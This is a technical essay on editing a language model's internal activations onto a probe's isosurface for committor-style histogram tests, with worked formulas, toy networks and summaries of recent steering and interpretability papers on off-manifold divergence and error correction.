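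With other scores, the weight can vary between activations. Some experimenters use the cosine similarity between an activation and a direction, which ignores the activation's length. At a fixed cosine, the gradient of this score is inversely proportional to the length $|h|$, so an activation twice as long should get twice the weight. If the score comes from a probe that is itself a small neural network, the gradient can vary across the isosurface in no simple way.

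Even with a constant weight, points on the isosurface aren't necessarily equally good, because the formula still includes the factor $\pi(x)$. Harvesting accounts for this factor automatically, since the model generates states in proportion to it. Editing an activation to move it onto the isosurface of a linear probe also needs no gradient correction, but it must account for $\pi(x)$ another way.

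## Editing a state so that the coordinate takes the chosen value

With editing, the experimenter doesn't have to search for undecided states. They take any state the model has reached, change one activation so that the state's coordinate equals $q^*$, and let the model continue. In the invented two-hump example, 300 edited states require only 300 base states, whereas harvesting required about 334,000 runs. However, any vector on the isosurface satisfies the condition, so there are infinitely many possible edits, and different edits may give the same base state different committors.

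### Formulas for moving an activation onto an isosurface

The examples below use a made-up two-number activation, $h = (1, 2)$, and probe weights $w = (3, 4)$, so $w \cdot h = 11$. The goal is to edit $h$ so that $w \cdot h = c$, with $c = 1$. If the probe has an offset $b$, a target raw score of $q^*$ means setting $c = q^* - b$.

The most common edit in the steering literature adds a fixed vector, $h' = h + \alpha v$. This changes the coordinate $w \cdot h$ by the same amount, $\alpha\, w \cdot v$, for every activation. If three states have $w \cdot h$ equal to 11, 6 and 1, a vector that lowers the first to 1 takes the others to $-4$ and $-9$. The values are as far apart as before, so adding a fixed vector cannot put the states on one isosurface.

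*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) sets addition beside two operations that use a threshold. A cap lowers any projection above the threshold to the threshold, and a floor raises any projection below it. Each leaves some activations alone, but applying both with the same threshold puts every projection exactly there. The combination is the shortest edit onto a linear isosurface:

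$$h' = h + \frac{c - w \cdot h}{|w|^2}\, w$$

This edit is the shortest because any change $d$ must satisfy $w \cdot d = c - w \cdot h$, and a change of given length affects $w \cdot h$ most when it is parallel to $w$. In the example, $h$ moves 2 units to $(-0.2, 0.4)$. *RAPTOR* (2026) solves a similar problem for logistic probes by finding the smallest steering strength that brings the probe's output to a target. It used a target of 0.9999 because the purpose was to force a behaviour. A histogram test would usually use a target of 0.5.

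Which edit is shortest depends on the units. Many probes first divide each number in the activation by its standard deviation. Suppose two numbers have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe gives them equal weight after this scaling. To raise the score by 1, the shortest edit in the original units moves the second number by a full standard deviation and barely changes the first. The shortest edit in the scaled units moves each by half a standard deviation.

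An experimenter can also reach the isosurface along another direction $v$, such as a steering vector:

$$h' = h + \frac{c - w \cdot h}{w \cdot v}\, v$$

This edit is $1/|\cos\theta|$ times as long as the shortest one, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $v$, so it becomes very long when the two are nearly perpendicular. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the median cosine between the probe weights and a vector almost identical to the difference between the class means was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so an edit along that vector would be three to four times as long as the shortest. A random direction in 4,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with $w$, which makes the edit about 60 times as long as the shortest.

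The longer edit may still be better. A classifier can weight some dimensions only to cancel noise they share with informative ones, so moving along $w$ may change the score without changing much of what the score normally tracks. The weights also vary more with the training data. When the researchers refitted each probe on different subsets of questions, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference between the means.

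The target value can also come from a donor, meaning another natural state. Setting $c = w \cdot h_{\text{donor}}$ copies one number and leaves the rest of the base activation unchanged, whereas replacing $h$ with $h_{\text{donor}}$ copies the whole activation. Donor states should probably be taken from a point before the behaviour appears in the text. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that steering vectors built from activations at the last token of a prompt asking for a behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over answers that already displayed it.

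Some methods also preserve the activation's length. Transformer layers usually normalise an activation before using it, so its direction tends to matter more than its length. *PIXEL* (2025) calculates the smallest edit at one position that reaches a chosen cosine similarity with a direction, and *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) fixes both the cosine and the length. If the coordinate is $w \cdot h$, however, simply rescaling after the edit undoes it. In the example, the shortest edit shrinks the vector to a fifth of its length, and stretching it back raises $w \cdot h$ from 1 to 5. To satisfy both conditions, the experimenter has to stretch only $h_\perp$, the part of $h$ perpendicular to $w$:

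$$h' = \frac{c}{|w|^2}\,w + \sqrt{|h|^2 - \frac{c^2}{|w|^2}}\;\frac{h_\perp}{|h_\perp|}$$

A solution exists only if $|c|/|w|$ is no greater than $|h|$. With two dimensions, $h_\perp$ is stretched more than fivefold, but in a real activation it normally makes up nearly all of the length, so it hardly changes.

| Edit of $h = (1, 2)$ | Result | $w \cdot h'$ | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the fixed vector $(-1, -1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 4 | 1.4 |
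| Shortest edit | $(-0.2, 0.4)$ | 1 | 2.0 |
| Along $v = (1, 0)$, cosine 0.6 | $(-2.3, 2)$ | 1 | 3.3 |
| Along $v = (4, -2.9)$, cosine 0.016 | $(-99, 74.5)$ | 1 | 124 |
| Replace with the donor $(-1, 1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ | 1 | 2.2 |
| Shortest edit, then rescale | $(-1, 2)$ | 5 | 2.0 |
| Keep the length and reach $c$ | $(-1.66, 1.50)$ | 1 | 2.7 |

A nonlinear probe $f(h)$ has a curved isosurface, so one step usually misses. The experimenter can repeat the shortest edit with the probe's local gradient in place of $w$:

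$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{q^* - f(h_k)}{|\nabla f(h_k)|^2}\,\nabla f(h_k)$$

For the invented probe $f(h) = h_1^2 + h_2$, starting from $(1, 1)$ with a target of 3, two minimum-norm steps take the score from 2 to 3.16 and then to 3.003. Such steps reach a nearby point on the isosurface, though not necessarily the nearest. With a flexible probe, they can also change the score through quirks of the probe unrelated to the model's behaviour. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes FishBack, a method that also takes minimum-norm steps, but towards a target probability of a concept. It measures the size of a step by a Fisher metric, which reflects how much the step changes the model's output.

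Whatever the formula, the experimenter should recompute $q$ after writing the edited vector into the model, because models often store activations as 16-bit numbers and rounding can shift $q$ slightly.

### Layer, position and stored activations

After processing a token, a transformer keeps a key and a value at each layer, not the activation itself. The keys determine how much later tokens attend to that position, and the values determine what they receive from it. The edit therefore has to happen while the model is processing the token. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a change spreads up through the remaining layers and on to future tokens, while the stored entries for past tokens stay fixed. A practical procedure is to process all but the last token of the prefix, process the last one with the edit, save the resulting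 keys and values, and start every continuation from that copy.

The choice of layer determines how much computation can respond to the edit. At the output of the final layer, the activation affects only the choice of the next token. The committor of the edited state $x'$ is then

$$p_B(x') = \sum_t P'(t)\; p_B(x, t)$$

where $P'(t)$ is the edited probability of token $t$, and $p_B(x,t)$ is the committor of the unedited prefix followed by $t$. So a final-layer edit only reweights natural states one token ahead. An edit further down also changes the keys and values in the layers above it, which later tokens can use directly.

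The edit is usually made at the last token. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) inserted activations at every position of 64 arithmetic prompts, and the last position consistently had the greatest effect on the answer. But an edit there leaves the old information at every earlier position, and the model may retrieve it.

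Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers among the examples. They then replaced the last token's activation with the one from a correctly paired prompt. Replacing it at one layer produced less than 2% of the gain from replacing it at that layer and every later one. The multi-layer replacement made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. One plausible explanation is that the higher layers rebuilt the shuffled task from the earlier tokens, though the experiment did not establish where the information was. A steering vector added only at the same single layer worked, but it was 26 to 77 times as long as the natural difference between the prompts' activations.

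Their other experiment shows that one edit can be enough. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each move. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activation at layer 12 and left the written token unchanged. The main model then calculated the next state from the flipped bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for random edits of the same dimension. In the first version, blocking a single attention link at layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicted the next state, removed 94% of the effect. Training had taught the model to retrieve the state from that token, but in ordinary reasoning the experimenter doesn't know whether later tokens will attend to the edited position.

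Setting the coordinate to $c$ at every position would remove more of the old information, but it would also give the edited states a history that natural states rarely have. The isosurface constrains the score only at the last position. Natural states that reach $q^*$ at the 150th token have varied scores at earlier tokens, and hardly any have had exactly $q^*$ throughout.

Editing the stored keys and values directly is no substitute either, because it leaves the candidate coordinate unchanged. The model has already computed the activation from which the experimenter reads that coordinate. Such edits can also damage the text. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), arithmetic on both keys and values reduced coherence to 27%, which the paper attributes to the way the model rotates each key according to its position. Editing only the values avoided that problem.

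### One edit, then unmodified generation

Steering at every token, unlike a single edit, changes the dynamics as well as the starting point. A made-up random walk shows how much this can matter. A walker moves one step up or down with equal probability and stops at 0 or 10. From position 2, it reaches 10 first with probability 0.2. A single push to position 3 raises this to 0.3. If the walker instead starts at 2 and gets a small push at every step, so that its chance of moving up is 55% rather than 50%, the probability is 0.38.

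Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) note in *Right Token, Right Time* that most steering methods intervene at every generated token, so the success rates of these methods are not committors. Repeating an intervention can greatly change the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* rotated the last activation of a prompt towards an average of activations that had led to the right answer. A single full rotation gave 80% accuracy in Llama and 82% in Qwen. Applying the same rotation at every generated token gave 6% in both models, and the outputs ran close to the length limit.

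A single edit can have lasting effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last prompt token, or only the first few tokens starting from it, then let the model generate normally. Across four models and five tasks, this often retained much of the control of continuous steering. On mathematics problems, the early steering still influenced how the model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. However, they chose the steering strength for its effect. In a histogram test, the target $q^*$ and the base state determine the size of the edit, so the edit may have much less effect.

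Code meant to edit the state once, at "the last position", will repeat the edit for every new token unless the experimenter switches it off after the prefix. If the code rebuilds the state from text for each continuation, it loses the edit.

### Checking the coordinate one token later

After the edit, the experimenter should let the model write one token, compute the coordinate again, and compare the result with the same measurement on harvested states. If harvested states at $q^* = 0$ average 0.1 one token later, edited states should average about the same. Suppose instead that the edit moved the base states from $-3$ to 0, and one token later they are back at $-2.9$. Then the edit changed the score at one position, but the text still produces the old value.

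Such a return is likely because, in a transformer, the layer-12 activation at the next token depends on earlier tokens only through keys and values computed below that layer's output. Editing the output of layer 12 leaves those keys and values unchanged, so it can affect the layer-12 score of a later token only by changing which tokens the model generates. If the edited and unedited runs generate the same next token, their scores at that token will be identical.

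Eshraghi and colleagues model this carry-over with a simple equation:

$$s_{t+1} = \phi\, s_t + (1-\phi)\,\beta_0 + g\, m_t + \eta_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the alignment of token $t$ with the steering direction, $\phi$ is how strongly that alignment persists, and $\beta_0$ is the level it settles at without steering. $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ is steered and 0 otherwise, $g$ is the effect of steering on the next token, and $\eta_t$ is noise. Under this equation, one edit adds $g\phi^{k-1}$ to the alignment $k$ tokens later. With invented values of $g = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.8$, the addition falls to about 0.07 after ten tokens. The equation is an assumption made to analyse a controller, but an experimenter could fit it to edited runs to measure how fast an edit fades.

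The keys and values above the edited layer still carry the edit, so a fading score does not prove that it has vanished. A probe at a higher layer can test for this by comparing the edited and unedited runs after both are forced to write the same next token. If neither the score nor this comparison shows a difference, the measured committor is probably close to that of the base state. The histogram would then describe states at $-3$ but be labeled $q^* = 0$. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether altered internal states or the generated text sustain the effect of a brief edit, and using both checks would help to distinguish these explanations.

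### How much of a state one activation carries

A transplant is the largest possible edit of a single activation, because it replaces the whole vector with a natural one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, from November 2026, tested transplants on 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks. Each model first solved a question step by step. The researchers then gave it the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the activation at the last prompt position with one from the same layer during the step-by-step solution. They repeated this for every token of the solution, up to 400, and recorded whether the model answered correctly each time.

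On average, 17% of the transplanted activations led to the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The share ranged across tasks from 4% to 47% in Llama and from 7% to 56% in Qwen. With the direct prompt and no transplant, Llama answered 46% correctly and Qwen 52%, so the typical transplant lowered accuracy. On arithmetic word problems, however, 26% of Llama's transplants led to the right answer, compared with 9% for the direct prompt.

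The step-by-step solutions ended correctly 69% and 77% of the time. So the full state, with its text and all its stored activations, usually led to the right answer, while one vector taken from it usually did not. This suggests that most of what determines the outcome lies outside any single late-layer activation, or at least that the model cannot use such an activation in a different context. The comparison with a committor is loose. The main experiments used only late layers, and the model always chose its most likely token, so each transplant gave one fixed outcome rather than a probability.

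Even successful transplants may make the vector seem to contain more than it did. In the earlier study by Mehrafarin and colleagues, which used only arithmetic word problems, many of the successful transplants in Llama made the model write out its reasoning despite the instruction not to. Transplants that produced a full written solution were correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that produced only an answer. In Qwen, transplants worked best at the last layer, where 35.3% succeeded. A transplant there can change only the first generated token, so the model must have worked out the rest from the question and the text it had already generated. When the researchers replaced successful transplants in Llama with random vectors of the same length, the model still gave the right answer 20.7% of the time.

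A single activation can nevertheless determine the outcome if it points in the right direction. In the November study, the researchers used the correct answers to build a separate direction for each question. Rotating the last activation of the direct prompt towards these directions raised accuracy to 85% and 86%. With directions averaged over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% and 50%, about the same as with no edit. A linear probe uses the same direction for every question, and the shortest edit moves the activation only along it. Such an edit could put every state at exactly $q^*$ and still leave most of their committors nearly unchanged.

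## Whether edited states leave the region natural states occupy

An edit can set an activation's coordinate to exactly $q^*$ and still produce a vector unlike any that the unmodified model computes. Researchers often call such a vector "off the manifold", which can mean three different things. The vector may be unreachable, meaning that no text makes the model compute exactly these numbers. It may be off-distribution, meaning that natural activations are rare or absent around it. Or later layers may process it differently from natural activations with the same coordinate value.

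Leaving the region that natural states occupy changes a committor only if the model then processes the state differently. Adding a billionth to one number in a natural activation probably gives a vector that no text produces. But the probabilities of later tokens vary smoothly with the activation, so the committor hardly changes. An off-distribution vector can also have an ordinary committor if it is unusual only in directions that have no effect on later layers. An edited state should be compared with natural states at $q^*$ rather than with the base state, because a successful edit should change what the model does next.

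### Activations that no prompt produces

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that steered activations are almost always unreachable by any prompt. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt gives one activation at a given layer and position. If prompt length is limited, the reachable activations are therefore finitely many points in a continuous space and take up none of its volume, so a random shift of an activation has zero probability of landing on one.

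Experimenters compute a steering vector from the model's own activations, so it isn't random. To cover this case, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and a candidate natural one as a function of the model's weights. For models with smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, which means it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weight settings with no volume. One setting with a nonzero distance therefore proves that the distance is nonzero for almost all settings. Mishra and colleagues construct such a setting for every pair of prompts. With randomly initialised weights, the steered activation almost surely differs from the natural one, and an earlier theorem extends this result to models after a finite number of training steps.

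A vector can be chosen to move an activation exactly onto that of another prompt. The two activations then match at that position, but almost surely differ at the next. Replacing an activation with a donor's has a similar effect: the new vector is reachable, but the stored keys and values for the earlier tokens still come from the base text.

The theorems assume that the experimenter adds the vector at every position, but a counting argument covers a single edit with a linear probe. The shortest edit moves each base activation along a line, which contains at most countably many reachable points. There are only countably many base states, so all but countably many values of $q^*$ give only unreachable vectors. But natural states also take only countably many values of $q$, so for nearly every $q^*$ the isosurface contains no natural state. Exact reachability is therefore too strict a standard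 for edited states.

Rounding complicates the counting further. An invented model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and activations of 4,000 16-bit numbers can store about $10^{19{,}266}$ different vectors. There are only $10^{750}$ prompts of 150 tokens, so these prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of the vectors. Beyond about 3,850 tokens, however, there are more prompts than vectors. The published proof does not cover rounding, but Mishra and colleagues obtained similar experimental results with a model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

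### Searching for the nearest prompt

The experiments used three small chat models (a Llama and a Gemma model with about 1 billion parameters each and a Qwen model with half a billion) and ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. An inversion algorithm called SipIt goes through the vocabulary at the first position until a token reproduces the given activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but when given steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

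The researchers then accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and the model responded to the recovered prompt as it normally would without steering. In Llama, even strong steering did not bring the activations closer to those of other tokens. An edited state therefore seems better described as its base state plus an offset than as a state from some other text.

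SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also tested longer ones. They placed between 1 and 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the test prompt and measured the distance between the resulting natural activations and the steered ones at matching positions. In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, while in Qwen and Gemma it rose only slightly. In another test, Llama copied a steered response word for word when instructed to, but its activations still did not match the steered ones.

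These distances combine all directions in activation space. Dozens of examples change the topic, format and position of the text as well as the behaviour, so the total distance could grow even if the activations moved the right way along the steering vector. More importantly, failing to find a match gives little information about how close the nearest reachable activation is. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work, but it matters much more than an exact match for a committor.

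An unreachable activation can even have the same effect as a reachable text, at least in one attention head. The head's output is a weighted average of the values stored for earlier tokens. Suppose an existing token has weight $a_t$ and value $v_t$, and an added prompt token has weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$. A single token can replace both if its weight and value are

$$a = a_t + a_p, \qquad v = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

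For example, two tokens with weights 2 and 1 and values 3 and 9 can be replaced by one with weight 3 and value 5. Zhu and Zhu prove that editing the existing token can give the same head output as adding the other token. This requires that some change to the activation alters how strongly the head attends to the token without altering the token's value. The match is exact for a family of later activations, and outside this family the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. They do not prove a match for the whole model, and matching usually becomes less accurate with more prompt tokens.

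*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) expresses the effect of any steering prompt as a change to the activations of the response tokens. This change depends in a complicated way on the prompt and the response so far, so a single fixed vector can usually only approximate it.

### How far common edits move activations

Some edits must leave the region that natural activations occupy, for geometric reasons alone. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the activation at $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of the one at $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$. This point is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, so it lies outside the disc even though each of its coordinate values occurs in a natural activation.

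One way to edit a natural state is to swap in the value of one coordinate from another natural state. Every such swap stays inside the region of natural states only if that region contains all combinations of its coordinates' allowed values. A convex region has this property only if it is a box aligned with the axes. For any other convex region, this theorem implies that some swaps land outside, but not that most do. If activations fill a disc evenly, for example, only about 9% of random swaps land outside it.

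Setting a probe score to $q^*$ is a swap of this kind, because it changes one coordinate and leaves the rest unchanged. Correlations make the problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score and a second coordinate are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. A typical base state with a score of $-2$ has a second coordinate of $-1.8$. Natural states with a score of 0 have second coordinates centred on 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.44. Editing the score from $-2$ to 0 leaves the second coordinate at $-1.8$, about four standard deviations from that centre, where the density is about 1/5,000 of its peak on that isosurface.

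Grant and colleagues measured how far activations diverge from natural ones under three kinds of intervention in language models. The kind most similar to steering adds the difference between two mean activations. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates activations as sums of a few learned directions. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new axes for activation space and swaps values along them between two states. For each method, they computed the earth mover's distance between intervened and natural activations, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. In all three cases, this distance was greater than the distance between sets of natural activations. They do not conclude that the methods are invalid, and some of these interventions predict behaviour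 very accurately.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly assumes that activations have a typical region and that output becomes less reliable as steering moves them away from it. Steering in a straight line may contribute to this, since *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that curved paths kept outputs much closer to natural behaviour.

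Because DAS has a training stage, Grant and colleagues could reduce its divergence by changing what it optimises. They added a counterfactual latent loss, which pulls each intervened activation $\hat h$ towards $h_{CL}$, the average of natural activations that already have the intended values:

$$L_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\hat h - h_{CL}|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this loss a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. On a synthetic task with ten classes, training only on a version of the loss restricted to the dimensions that affect behaviour gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007 along those dimensions, compared with 0.032 for training only on behaviour. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence predicted lower accuracy on classes outside the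 training set, and accounted for 73% of the variation. But as the paper points out, a smaller divergence does not guarantee that the network processes the activation normally.

### A network with a hidden pathway

An off-distribution activation can produce the expected behaviour by an abnormal route. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that takes an activation of four numbers and computes three units:

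$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)$$

$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and a positive score means class A. The network has two natural states of each class. The average A state is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ and the average B state is $(0, 0, 1, 0.5)$, so the mean-difference vector from B to A is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The last three rows of the table use the same network but show states that the published example doesn't list.

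| State | Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A1 | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Natural A2 | $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Natural B1 | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B2 | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 plus mean difference | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B2 plus mean difference | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
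| Midpoint of A1 and A2 | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 moved to the A isosurface | $(0.33, 0.33, 1, -0.33)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 moved to the A isosurface | $(0.67, 0.67, 1, 0.33)$ | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

Adding the mean difference changes the class of both B states to A, so checking only the class would give two successes. The edited B2 activates unit 1, as the natural state A1 does, but the edited B1 activates only unit 3, which is zero for all four natural states. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway, because it is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour after an intervention. Flipping B1 therefore provides no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

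As a check, they project the edited B1 onto the region between the natural A states, here the line segment from A1 to A2. It lands on the midpoint, where the score is exactly 0, so the flip disappears. They take this as confirmation that divergence caused the flip. The check is less convincing than it looks, because the edited B2 projects onto the same midpoint and also loses its flip, although that flip used an ordinary unit. The network puts the midpoint in class B even though it is the average of two A states, so a state that lies between natural states doesn't necessarily behave like one. The counterfactual latent loss could have the same problem, since its target is also an average.

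An edit onto an isosurface can fail in this network even if it doesn't use the hidden pathway. If the probe weights $w$ are the mean-difference vector, both natural A states have $w \cdot h = 0.5$. The shortest edits that bring B1 and B2 to this value leave unit 3 at zero, but the edited B1 stays in class B while the edited B2 moves to class A. The edited states therefore fall in both classes at a value where all natural states are in class A, which would distort the histogram in a committor test.

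A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal $v_4$. Adding the mean difference to B1 gives classes A, B and C scores of 0.25, 0.25 and $v_4 - 0.5$, with ties going to the earlier class. The network outputs A until $v_4$ exceeds 0.75, then C. With the published weights, no natural state leads to C until $v_4$ exceeds 1.25, so the edit has made the network more sensitive to a signal that was absent during the experimenter's check.

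An edited state and a natural one could produce identical next-token probabilities, yet diverge fifty tokens later when the model reaches a step that depends on the altered activation. This is called a dormant behavioural change. It matters for committors because every sampled continuation supplies a different context in which the change could appear.

### Divergence that changes nothing

Large departures from the natural distribution can also be harmless. In the three-unit network, $h_3$ equals 1 in every natural state and feeds only into unit 3, with a negative weight. Raising $h_3$ from 1 to 5 puts the state far outside the natural distribution, but unit 3 stays at zero, so the score does not change.

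Grant and colleagues describe the general case with matrices. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, any change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ has no effect, because

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

They define the behavioural null-space of a computation with many layers as the set of changes that leave its output the same for every state in a specified set. In another of their examples, two quantities normally rise and fall together, and later layers use only the sign of the second. Copying a low positive value of the second quantity into a state where the first is high creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output is the same because the sign remains positive.

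They stress that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the experiment's purpose. In a committor test, the unnatural part of the edit should have no effect, but the change in the coordinate should have the same effect as in natural states. An edit that lies entirely in the behavioural null-space invalidates the test, as a faded edit does, because the histogram then describes the base states.

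### How real models respond to perturbations

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports regions where small changes to a language model's activations barely affect its output, separated by boundaries where the output is very sensitive to such changes. These regions become more distinct with more training and in larger models. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* similarly reports that moving an activation gradually from its value on one input towards its value on another changes little downstream for most of the way, then causes a sudden shift.

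More recent measurements show that the response depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations in an early layer of six models while preserving their length, and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had almost no effect. The researchers then compared rotations towards two contrastive directions, which they built from matched prompts in the same way as steering vectors, with rotations towards mixtures of the two. Let $x$ and $y$ be the components of a rotation that just reaches a chosen level of response, each divided by the amount needed in that direction alone. They fitted

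$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

If only the overall size of the rotation mattered, $p$ would be 2. The median $p$ was 2.30 for contrastive directions in Gemma-2-9B and about 2.0 for random ones. At $p = 2.3$, an equal mixture has to be about 5% larger than at $p = 2$ to produce the same response. The models are therefore slightly more sensitive to pure contrastive directions than to mixtures of them.

An edit to a probe score may be small enough to fall within the insensitive range. If an activation had 4,000 numbers, each with a variance of 1, its length would be about 63, and moving it three standard deviations in one direction would rotate it by less than 3°. The Gemma examples in which the written text clearly changed used rotations of 20° and 30°. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a three-standard-deviation change in a real probe's score could require a much larger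 rotation, but it may still have no effect on the answer.

Later layers may also remove part of a larger edit. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a steering vector and compared the altered activations with the originals at each later layer. The two sets of activations became more similar, and the projection of their difference on the injected direction decayed exponentially. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention that their results could reflect a mechanism that returns activations to the natural manifold. Such a mechanism would help the histogram test if it removed only the unnatural part of an edit, but it might equally remove the intended change in the coordinate.

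In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that models process natural and artificial activations differently. They generated random vectors with the same mean and covariances as natural activations and passed both kinds through blocks of layers. Natural activations usually became longer, but the artificial ones became shorter at many layers. At the best layer of each model, this difference distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo. (An AUROC is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen natural activation above a randomly chosen artificial one, so 0.5 is chance.) Artificial activations can therefore match the mean and covariances of natural ones and still produce an abnormal response. As the artificial activations passed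 through more layers, their growth approached that of natural ones.

Finlayson and colleagues also report that each natural activation lies in a basin, where the layers squeeze nearby vectors together, and that a barrier, where the layers spread vectors apart, usually separates two natural activations. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful responses lay in different basins along the steering direction. Moving only the first response token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

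Steering usually moves a state toward the far basin, whereas a histogram test at $q^* = 0$ would move it to the middle. If "yes" and "no" have basins like these, the edited state could end up near the barrier, where small differences between base states grow from layer to layer. Natural undecided states may lie in a different region, for example when a model has not finished its calculation and scores zero because neither answer is present yet. This is a conjecture, since nobody has compared edited and natural midpoints, but it is a good reason not to infer the behaviour of midpoint edits from successful steering.

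Some measurements do not fit a simple account of error correction. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked small perturbations around a token and found that they grew rapidly in the first few layers, remained large through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. The effect was almost exactly proportional to the perturbation's initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, so the network did not cancel small perturbations. At still smaller scales, rounding dominates. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that most microscopic changes had no measurable effect and that a few caused sudden jumps. A flat response at that scale is therefore not evidence that the network is robust to an edit several standard deviations in size.

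A perturbation may affect a model even when its output remains fluent. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models gave a sentence a lower probability when researchers added noise to its activations. The researchers speculate that models may track how far activations lie from the expected manifold, but they did not test this.

### Prompting and steering as shifts of one belief

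The most optimistic view of edited states is that steering and prompting do the same thing by different means. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, suppose that a model's behaviour reflects its belief in a concept $c$, for example that it should answer as a particular persona. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the concept are the sum of a prior term and an evidence term. Examples in the prompt add evidence, while steering changes the prior:

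$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The steering term is linear because the theory treats the log-odds as a linear probe score. The exponent lets each additional example count for less than the one before.

With invented constants $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, because $\sqrt{16} = 4$ offsets $b$. At a steering strength of 1, it needs 4 examples. If the theory is right, the model has the same belief in both cases, and an edited activation could replace a natural one from a longer prompt.

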